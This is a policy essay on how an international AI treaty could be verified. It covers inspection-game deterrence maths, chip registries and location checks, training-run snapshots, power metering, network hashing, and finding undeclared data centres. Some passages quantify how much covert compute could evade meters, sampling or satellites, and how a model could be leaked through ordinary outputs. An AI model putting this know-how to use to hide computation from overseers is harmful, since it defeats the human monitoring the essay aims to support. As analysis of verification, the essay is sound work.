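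Experiments support only part of the theory. According to the literature review in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), heavier punishments reduce inspections in the laboratory, but offenders also respond to the penalty more than the equilibrium predicts. Tullock (1995), in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, objects that Tsebelis's argument assumes police can cut enforcement for their own purposes, although police have supervisors. The objection seems stronger for a treaty inspectorate because the treaty's members may set the number of inspections in advance, but they can also cut the inspectorate's budget once everyone appears to be complying.

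### Announcing the inspection rate

Suppose the inspector publicly commits to an inspection rate before the state decides what to do. With a G of 10 and an L of 30, the state is indifferent at 25%, so the inspector announces 26%. The state then does best by always complying, and violations fall from 5% to zero. In the mixed equilibrium, the inspector loses an average of 1 per period to inspections and undetected violations combined. Under the commitment, it loses an average of only 0.26, all from inspections.

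Game theorists call this inspector leadership. The inspector announces the inspection rate but keeps the dates random, since a state that knew the dates could violate on other days. A heavier penalty reduces the number of inspections needed, as it did in Tsebelis's game, but it is more useful here because the state no longer responds by violating at a steady rate.

The commitment can work without additional inspections. In the published version of *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), the inspector announces the same randomised schedule it would have used anyway, and the other side switches from occasional violation to compliance for as long as inspections remain. Under an annual quota, once the inspectors have used their final visit, the state faces no risk of inspection until the new year, so a sensible quota would leave some chance of another inspection until the year ends.

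*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) says that various international safeguards systems already use the principle. The commitment is hard to keep because, if every state complies, each inspection looks like a waste of money. An inspector who skips inspections for that reason is back in the original game. A treaty could make backing out harder by fixing the number of inspections in its text, funding them for several years and drawing the sites by a public lottery.

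The parties would still have to agree on the number of inspections. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the numbers each side proposed were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The two sides failed to agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which required intrusive verification.

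### False alarms

Inspectors can also accuse a state that has done nothing wrong. Suppose they compare the electricity a data centre uses with the work it reports, and raise an alarm if too much of it is unexplained. Lowering the threshold for the alarm exposes more hidden training runs, but it also leads to more false alarms caused by faulty meters and careless paperwork.

Avenhaus adds this to the deterrence condition. Let a be the chance of a false alarm for a compliant state, and F the cost to that state of a false accusation. Complying now has an average cost of a × F, so, if punishment always follows an alarm, deterrence requires

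p > (G + a × F) / (G + L)

The next table uses G = 10, L = 30 and F = 20. Its detection and false-alarm rates are invented for illustration.

| Unexplained electricity that triggers an alarm | Violations detected | Compliant states accused | Average result of complying | Average result of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1% | −0.2 | +2 |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | −1 | −14 |
| 1% | 70% | 60% | −12 | −18 |

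With an alarm threshold of 10%, so many violations go undetected that a state does better by cheating. At 5%, the payoff from complying is 13 higher than the payoff from cheating. Lowering the threshold to 1% catches a few more violations but reduces that advantage to 6, because an honest state then has a good chance of being treated as a cheat. An honest state may also leave the agreement unless it values membership at more than 12.

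False alarms also become a larger share of all alarms as deterrence improves. If 50 of 1,000 inspected operators are cheating, inspectors using the 5% threshold catch 30 of them and falsely accuse about 48 of the other 950. If only 10 are cheating, inspectors catch 6 and falsely accuse about 50. Most alarms would therefore be wrong if nearly everyone complies with the agreement, which is a good reason to follow an alarm with a closer inspection before imposing a penalty.

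*Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms, which affects how sensitive a test for violations should be. In Avenhaus's version of the leadership game, the inspector announces a false-alarm rate, which also determines how likely the test is to miss a violation. The inspector's best choice is the lowest rate that still makes compliance worthwhile for the state. A higher rate would make the test more sensitive, but because the state is already complying, it would only add false accusations.

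Heavier penalties have a similar drawback. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that larger fines deter cheating but may also discourage developers from joining, while better detection deters cheating without that effect. Suppose a falsely accused party loses the same L as a guilty one, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. A compliant party then expects to lose 1.5 if L is 30 and 15 if L is 300. Few parties would join an agreement worth 10 to them if L were 300.

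### Divided governments, unknown gains and costly penalties

These models represent a state as one rational actor, but the people who order a violation may not suffer the penalty. A minister could take credit for a breakthrough and leave office before the embargo begins. A company could train a forbidden model without its government's knowledge. A penalty on the country would then deter the company only if the government passed it on.

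The enforcer may also be divided. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a coalition that has to vote on its response, and examines which voting rules deter best. Suppose each of five governments has an 80% chance of supporting punishment, independently of the others. If punishment requires a unanimous vote, q is about 33%, but if it requires only three votes, q is about 94%. With a G of 10 and an L of 30, the unanimous coalition needs a detection rate above 76%, while the majority coalition needs one above about 27%. Real governments influence one another, so the actual gap may be smaller. A rule that makes punishment easier also makes it easier to punish on a false alarm.

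Inspectors also have to estimate G. The inspector who announced a rate of 26% assumed a G of 10, and a state with a G of 11 would cheat. Inspecting half the time would deter any state with a G below 30, but would cost nearly twice as much. A state that wants to dominate its rivals has more to gain from cheating than one content with its present position, so a rate chosen for a typical state could easily fail to deter the most ambitious one. Tsebelis's equilibrium still holds under slight uncertainty about the other side's payoffs, but uncertainty about a rival's ambitions may be large.

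Deterrence also depends on whether countries are willing to pay for enforcement. In Gan's main example, each country gains 1.5 from the agreement before paying for monitoring, and enough monitoring to deter a violation costs it 0.86. If monitoring were twice as expensive, it could still deter violations, but neither country would agree to pay for it. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* predicts that enforcement costs will grow over time, because more actors will have a reason to seek dangerous capabilities as these become cheaper to acquire. Enforcement may eventually cost more than a regime can sustain.

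Punishing a violator can also harm the country that imposes the punishment. The only punishment in Gan's model is for the compliant country to restart its own programme, which turns a secret advance into an open race. Racing gives that country a payoff of 1.0, while continuing to wait gives it 0.6, so the threat is credible. But these payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, compared with 20% if only one advances. If the chance of catastrophe in a race rose above about 53% and nothing else changed, the compliant country would do better to let the violator win, and a violator who understood this would not expect to be punished. A penalty that hurt the violator without starting a race would avoid this problem.

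## Monitoring declared chips and the secrets it exposes

A treaty can set penalties, but achieving a 25% or 60% chance of detection depends on inspections in warehouses and data centres. For declared chips, inspectors need to know where each chip is, to deter diversion, and what it is computing, to deter misuse. Undeclared chips are a separate problem because they are missing from the list that inspectors sample from.

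### From the factory to the scrapyard

Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each major bloc watch chip production in person and through cameras, and that every relevant chip be listed in a registry with its owner and, ideally, its location. Without a registry, inspectors could not pick a country's chips at random, and a government that discovered a violation might not know whom to hold responsible. Chips made before the agreement would be added through a census based on the makers' records. Aarne and Petrie expect the census to have good coverage because a few multinational companies hold most of these chips, although a government could press its own companies to falsify their records.

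Chips are harder to monitor on their way to the data centre. Aarne and Petrie recommend packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest tracing a random sample of chips through invoices, bills of lading and warehouse records. They rate this as the least effective way of checking location, because smugglers can forge documents and US sellers are mostly not liable for what happens after a distributor resells the chips.

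Inspectors can check a chip's location remotely once a data centre has installed it and connected it to a network. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only the chip's secret key can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Optical fibre carries signals at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply proves much less, because an ordinary network fault can delay a reply from a nearby chip. The method also depends on keeping the key secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as the method's main security problem.

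Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for H100s, and Nvidia is developing opt-in software on the same principle. Smugglers presumably would not opt in, so the checks deter diversion only if a government makes them compulsory. The checks also don't work while a chip is in a box, so chips are most vulnerable to diversion during shipping and storage.

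Physical inspection can catch what remote checks miss. An inspector compares serial numbers with the registry, looks for signs of tampering and confirms that the equipment works. The last step is necessary because smugglers may set out dummy servers for inspectors to find, as US prosecutors alleged in 2026. Avellar and Grunewald consider visits highly effective but too expensive to be routine. A cheaper option is to pick a few chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy. Data centres are used to removing faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs found that operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults.

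Discarded chips need tracking too. If owners discard about 0.45% of their chips each year, the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's estimate would produce about 91,000 discarded chips a year. If nobody checks them, an owner can remove a working chip from the count by reporting it as broken. Aarne and Petrie would require owners to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

The United States may soon require part of this system for its exports. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would count periodic on-site audits as such a mechanism. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so owners might know the dates in advance.

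The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but Congress had not yet passed it.

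### How many chips to test

A chip that someone altered during production could later send false reports, so inspectors also need to take some new chips apart. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in a thousand. If inspectors test each chip with probability r, an altered chip escapes with probability 1 − r, and all of n altered chips escape with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

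1 − (1 − r)^n

If a fraction r = 1/1000 of chips is sampled and n = 1,000 chips have been altered, the chance of sampling at least one altered chip is 63%. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure, but their footnote mislabels the formula as the chance of sampling none. The chance falls to 10% with 100 altered chips and rises to 99% with 5,000. Sampling is therefore good at catching the large violations that a secret training run would require, but poor at catching a single altered chip, which Aarne and Petrie warn may be enough to leak a finished model.

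The formula assumes that a test always detects an altered chip. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching one of 1,000 falls from 63% to 39%.

Whether a 63% chance of detection is enough depends on the penalty. For a violator who gains 10 by cheating and is always punished when detected, 63% is more than twice what deterrence requires if the loss is 30. If the loss is 5, deterrence requires 67%, so 63% is slightly too low. Testing one chip in 900 would make up the difference, so at this stage a modest increase in inspection can compensate for a weak penalty.

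### Snapshots of a training run

A chip can run a forbidden training job without leaving its registered rack. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to detect this. At random moments, software built into the chip would copy whatever part of the model's weights was in the chip's memory and store a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code that anyone with the same data can recompute, but that does not reveal the data. The developer would separately keep a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.

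When inspectors later select a chip, they read its stored hashes, check it for tampering and ask the developer for the transcript behind each hash. They then re-run parts of the training to see whether this produces the recorded weights. Shavit conjectures that a convincing false transcript would be very hard to construct, because a model's weights depend so closely on how the developer trained it. From a true transcript, inspectors can calculate how much compute the run used.

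Inspectors need to find only one chip from the forbidden run to catch it. Shavit calculated how many chips they would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, assuming each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average and runs at the full speed of an H100.

| Size of forbidden run | Inspections a year for 100,000 chips | Inspections a year for 10 million chips |
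|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger training runs are easier to detect because they use more of the chips. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could find runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in a world with 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Epoch AI now estimates that there are 20.2 million chips, which would require about 470 inspectors if Shavit's other assumptions hold. Finding runs of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would require about 4,600. The stricter limit gives a violator more to gain, as the earlier comparison of caps showed, and requires about ten times as many inspectors for the same chance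 of detection.

These numbers apply only to runs that reach twice the limit. A snapshot from the first half of such a run shows a model that was still within the limit, so it isn't evidence of a violation. To catch a run sooner, inspectors have to look for smaller runs, which takes more inspections.

The software in Shavit's scheme also has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so owners would need exemptions for some chips. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. The scheme can therefore show that no forbidden run took place on the monitored chips, but an owner could still carry one out on exempt chips.

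### Accounting for the remaining hours

Inspectors can check for a violation without identifying the forbidden job directly. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre lists everything its chips did and inspectors re-run a sample of the work to check the list. If the list is accurate, inspectors can see whether enough chip-hours are left over for a violation.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 6.9 million. If inspectors can account for 90% of those 7.2 million chip-hours, the remaining 720,000 are enough for a run of about 10^24 FLOP, well below a 10^25 limit. But an operator with that much unexplained time every month could reach the limit in ten months, so inspectors have to track the total unexplained time over as long a period as a training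 run might last.

Inspectors could check the total by metering electricity, since every operation uses energy. However, the energy per operation varies a great deal with the type of work, so the same meter reading can correspond to very different amounts of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on Nvidia's A100 in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. They calculated that, in the worst case, an inspector with a perfect meter who knew the number format of the declared work still could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips perform more operations per second in simpler formats. In trials, they hid 41%.

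Additional checks help, but they depend on one another. If inspectors re-run the declared work and can also observe the chip's clock speed, the worst case falls to 34%. No deployable method lets them observe the clock speed, and re-running the work without that information barely improves on the meter. With two further assumptions, about the type of hidden work and the chip's idle power, the figure falls to 5.9%. Kimpson and colleagues tested single chips, so the figure for a data centre is unclear. If it were also 5.9%, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could still hide 10^25 FLOP in about 200 days.

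Another approach is to look for patterns that distinguish training from other work. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), classifiers that use power, network and processor data have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those results came from cooperative settings, and Kimpson and colleagues cite newer work in which classifiers became less accurate when someone had disguised the job.

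### Watching the network

An operator gains little from a secret training run if it cannot get the model out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would record a hash of all data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but they could later pick some at random and require the operator to produce the original data. A separate secure facility would then check that data against the declared work.

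The sampling formula applies here too, with the roles reversed. If the operator has misreported a fraction f of the records and inspectors check k of them, they catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. Checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1% of records, however much traffic the data centre handles.

Nobody has yet built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator could hide some information in a model's ordinary answers, because re-running a model does not always reproduce them exactly. In their worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect this leak to shrink as inference becomes more exactly reproducible. The device also does not stop the forbidden computation, and it is useless if the building has another connection to the outside.

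Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler restriction on the network, which would allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text answers but not the much larger flow of data in a conventional distributed training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. The restriction becomes less effective as researchers find ways to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

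### Guarantees in the hardware

The most ambitious proposals build the check into the chip or attach it permanently. Aarne and Petrie's guarantee processor, for example, would count an AI chip's FLOP by observing the data going in and out. Ansari describes a related design in which 10,000 security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, would together take up less than 1% of an H100.

Making such a device trustworthy to rivals is harder. The owner has years of physical access to it, and each government may suspect that the other built in a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. They think this might raise the cost of the security features from about 5% of the chip's price to 10%, which seems a tolerable cost for not having to trust a rival's engineers.

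Some of the underlying technology, known as confidential computing, is already on sale. It isolates data inside a processor so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that uses it to protect customers' requests to AI models, as well as similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. These products protect a customer from a cloud provider, but under a treaty they would have to withstand a government that owns the hardware and can take it apart.

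### What inspectors could use in 2026

| Method | Mainly deters | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits and cameras | Diversion | Usable now, but intrusive |
| Registry of chips | Diversion | Needs organisation more than new technology |
| Remote location checks | Diversion | Basic version works on H100s |
| Power meters | Misuse | Usable as a rough check, weak alone |
| Re-running declared work | Misuse | Research, and needs a computer that both sides trust |
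| Hashing network traffic | Misuse | Design without a full prototype |
| Guarantees in hardware | Both | Years of development remain |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Both | Usable now, with uncertain effect |

Methods for locating chips are mostly more mature than methods for showing what chips are doing, so an agreement signed today could deter diversion better than misuse. Ansari graded 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs, such as tamper-resistant FLOP counters, are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would then need another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If chipmakers began now, the chips would reach that point some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version of the guarantee processor, which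 they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining six kinds of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Any one of them might eventually be enough on its own, and a violator would have to get past all six. The three that rely on people are available sooner, but their value depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. Violators will probably be able to circumvent the three technical ones until there is much more research and adversarial testing.

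Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. If inspectors cannot verify a computation remotely, they can enter the building, install cameras and perhaps examine the code. A government that would let a hash leave its data centre may well refuse that kind of access.

### When monitoring reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this conflict helps explain why arms control is so rare. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) summarises their argument. A state wants enough access to its rival's facilities to confirm that the rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses that the first state could exploit in a war. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, the two sides cannot reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one.

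Weaker penalties make this conflict worse, because inspectors must look more closely to deter cheating. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a state before counting the secrets it would expose, and each additional ten percentage points of detection exposes secrets worth 3. When the loss from being caught is 30, deterrence requires a 25% chance of detection, which exposes secrets worth 7.5, so the state signs. If the loss is only 5, the required chance rises to 67%, which exposes secrets worth about 20, and the state refuses. Weak penalties can therefore prevent an agreement as well as encourage cheating on one.

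How much an inspector learns by accident also depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley also discusses, ask how easily an observer can distinguish a weapon from its civilian equivalent, and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, so inspectors can count them by satellite. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector may have to walk through a company's laboratory to find out which. Daley thinks this difficulty and disputes over trade and biodefence are among the reasons the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system.

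Data centres fall somewhere between these cases. They are large and use a lot of power, so outsiders can often find them, but the same chips may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day. Checking that a training run stayed below a limit could involve information about how many chips a state has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. Daley notes that a rival could use this information to learn how quickly the state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. The rival could also learn how a leading laboratory organises its training, which is very valuable commercially.

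### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in early 1963, in talks that failed to produce a ban on underground nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Each visit would reassure the Americans but also give them an opportunity to spy. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and that the United States wanted seven.

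A rough calculation shows how much the four extra visits could have improved the odds of catching a secret test. If 20 tremors a year looked suspicious, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors picked which to visit at random, three visits would find the test 15% of the time and seven would find it 35% of the time. With three secret tests in the year, the chances of finding at least one would be 40% and 75%. The figure of 20 is invented, but under these assumptions either three or seven visits might be enough to deter one violator and too few to deter another. Seismologists could estimate how many tremors would be ambiguous, but they could not say how much Moscow stood to gain from a secret test or how much risk Washington should accept.

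Opponents of a ban could exploit that uncertainty. Daley describes an argument over a technique for muffling the seismic signal of an explosion. The technique was real, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions. Opponents emphasised the assumptions that made it look easy and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters emphasised how difficult the technique would be to use and what would happen to a state that got caught. The gap between three and seven was one obstacle, but the two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

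Daley expects similar arguments about AI and thinks they could escalate. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves doubts about its compliance. Critics within the rival state use those doubts to demand more access, which makes the first state more worried about espionage. Better analytical tools do not necessarily help, because software that finds a hidden training run in a set of records can also find other secrets in them. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival may be able to infer in ten years from data the rival stores today.

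### Revealing only whether a party complied

The best reply to this objection is that monitoring need not reveal everything the monitor measures. Daley proposes requiring "filterability", which means that the system separates evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected state can verify what information left its facilities. Cankaya and colleagues designed a network device with this aim. Passive splitters in its optical fibres let the operator see every signal sent to the inspectors and confirm that it contains only hashes. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors similarly verify a transcript on a neutral computer without reading the training data.

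In principle, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to prove that a computation followed a rule while keeping the model secret. In 2023 Shavit judged such methods too inefficient for verifying the training of leading models. Proofs are also slow for the easier task of showing that a finished model produced a particular answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. The paper's faster alternative checks a random sample of the steps in the calculation, so its guarantee is statistical and weaker than that of a full proof.

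Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced what verification reveals in six limited tasks. That shows the goal is reasonable, but a treaty would have to protect many data centres from a hostile intelligence service for years. If a laboratory has to produce an answer for every run, even a bare "compliant" can reveal how often it trains new models, because the answers are dated. A rival can combine those dates with satellite images, power records and job advertisements.

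Most of the methods that best protect secrets are not ready yet. Governments that wanted an agreement soon would have to accept either intrusive visits or a lower chance of detection, with a heavier penalty to compensate.

They could also ask for less. Daley's main example is an agreement that requires states to declare large training runs in advance and let others monitor them, without capping their size. A state that may legally train models of any size has less reason to train them in secret. In the numerical example, if this reduced the gain from cheating from 10 to 2, a loss of 5 would deter cheating at a 29% chance of detection instead of 67%. The state would lose 8.6 from exposed secrets, and it would sign. Daley thinks such a bargain is most plausible when neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A state that expected a permanent lead would still gain a great deal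 from surprise.

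## Finding chips that were never declared

Random sampling cannot catch chips the owner left off the list, and neither can the location checks, power meters or snapshots. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a halt to AI development.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by comparing their three enforcement problems. Two of them have a last resort. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored data centre is doing, they can cut its power, and if they cannot follow new chips to their destinations, governments can halt production at the few factories that make them. Hidden capacity has no such last resort, because inspectors cannot cut power to a building they have not found. Two of the eight proposals in their survey, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, include no method of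 looking for such buildings.

### What a data centre looks like from outside

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which has to leave the building, so cooling equipment is the best visual clue. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need an array of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building with that much cooling is therefore unusual enough to stand out in a satellite image, but smaller clusters would not stand out in this way.

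| Cluster in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling visible outside | Where similar cooling is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small condensers | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Electricity records provide a second clue, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. A utility would notice a 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A 100 kW cluster looks like millions of other mid-sized commercial customers. A site that generates its own power does not appear in the utility's records.

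Investigators can learn more by combining clues. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment, regulatory filings and data on chip availability to estimate that one Google site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s. Google is not hiding the site, yet Epoch calls its guess about who uses the chips speculative. Epoch also expects to miss some obscure sites. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch thinks the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

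Paper records have similar gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests examining the sales of data-centre suppliers, since a cluster needs many specialised components besides chips. But a buyer who wants secrecy will try to stay out of such records. C4ADS (2026), a research group, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about half a year. That is a tiny number compared with any estimate of the chips smuggled into China.

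The methods also differ in how much help they need from the suspected state, a distinction that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* uses to classify them. Satellites need no permission, but aircraft need access to airspace, power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, and inspectors need access to the site. A state that is hiding chips can refuse all three, which is presumably why IFP, a US think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute unilaterally.

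### How firm the 10 MW limit is

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller clusters are much harder to detect. Their figure for satellite detection comes from one open-source classifier by Joshua Clymer. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

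There were only four small sites, and a classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. There were also no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results would fit a limit of 4 MW just as well. The cooling evidence gives the higher figure some independent support, since cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study cannot establish the size of the smallest detectable facility, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

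The amount of compute a site could conceal also depends on its chips, because satellites detect signs of heat rather than computing power. Epoch's figures for the Omaha site imply about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment today and 2,290 in late 2028, after Google installs newer chips. At those rates, 10 MW of equipment would provide 8,400 H100-equivalents now and 22,900 in 2028. If the parties sign an agreement later, a building of the same size could conceal more compute.

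Undeclared chips are harder to find when someone is deliberately hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could confidently rule out a hidden cluster of between 10,000 and 100,000. With just 1,000, a tenth of the lower figure, a violator could reach the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP, in about a month.

A hidden site is probably easiest to find while it is under construction. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found this for seabed sites, which are hard to detect once running but require conspicuous ships and shipyards to build and maintain. They consider such sites less likely than hidden ones on land. Whether on land or the seabed, a state that finished building before the agreement began would have done the most visible work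 when nobody was required to report it.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Another approach is to subtract the chips with known owners from the total produced. By Epoch AI's figures, 20.2 million frontier chips were produced and 15.7 million were traced to a company, which leaves 4.5 million. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch attributed about 1.12 million of these to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

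Epoch AI says its "Other" category includes smaller cloud companies, businesses that run their own AI systems and scientific laboratories, so the 4.5 million chips are not necessarily hidden. Tesla, for example, has disclosed that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025. Some chips may not have reached their final owner yet, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to the server assembler, which can be months before installation. An owner may also be missing from the count because no analyst has published an estimate.

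The remainder is therefore an upper bound on the number of chips that unknown owners could be hiding. The true number could be anywhere from zero to 4.5 million, and the subtraction is no reason to think it is near the top. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. This would lower the bound even if it uncovered no hidden clusters.

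Some of the chips that Epoch AI could not assign to a named company are probably hidden. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Epoch AI assumes that these did not come from the largest customers' purchases, so they would be among the unassigned chips.

The upper bound is also less certain than the subtraction makes it look. Epoch calculates its totals mainly from revenue, prices and analysts' reports, and a 2% error in the world total would be about 400,000 chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, calls China's total compute an unanswered question in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* It tries to estimate the total in two ways, by counting the chips China could have obtained and by working out how many its models need.

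A known owner can hide chips too. Epoch tracks who owns chips but not where they are, and its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the world's stock. If a government ordered one of its companies to leave a cluster out of its declaration, those chips would be among the 15.7 million that Epoch has already traced. The upper bound therefore covers all hidden chips only if every known owner declares honestly.

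Epoch's current count links 78% of the world's chip stock to a company. Inspectors would have to account for a much larger share to rule out a dangerous cluster by counting alone. If each chip counts as one H100, they would need to account for 99.5% of the stock to rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, and 99.95% to rule out one of 10,000.

### How many chips a treaty might miss

Nobody has tested how well a treaty would perform, so the available figures are guesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, includes a plan for locating existing chips and monitoring them. Scher has guessed that the plan would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, while stressing that nobody knows. By that guess, the treaty would find between 97.5% and 99.95% of today's stock, but 500,000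 missed H100-equivalents would still be enough for five hidden clusters of 100,000 each.

A second estimate accompanies AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post by the same group, estimates how much compute China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, assuming a competent effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for detection.

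That median is three times the top of Scher's range, but much of the difference comes from when the agreement begins. For 1.5 million to be within 1.4% of the world's compute, the world must have at least 107 million H100-equivalents, more than five times today's stock. Applied to today's stock, the same percentages give about 20,000 to 280,000, which is inside Scher's range. The match between the two estimates is weak evidence, because both are judgements and the AI Futures Project says its own team had differing intuitions about covert projects.

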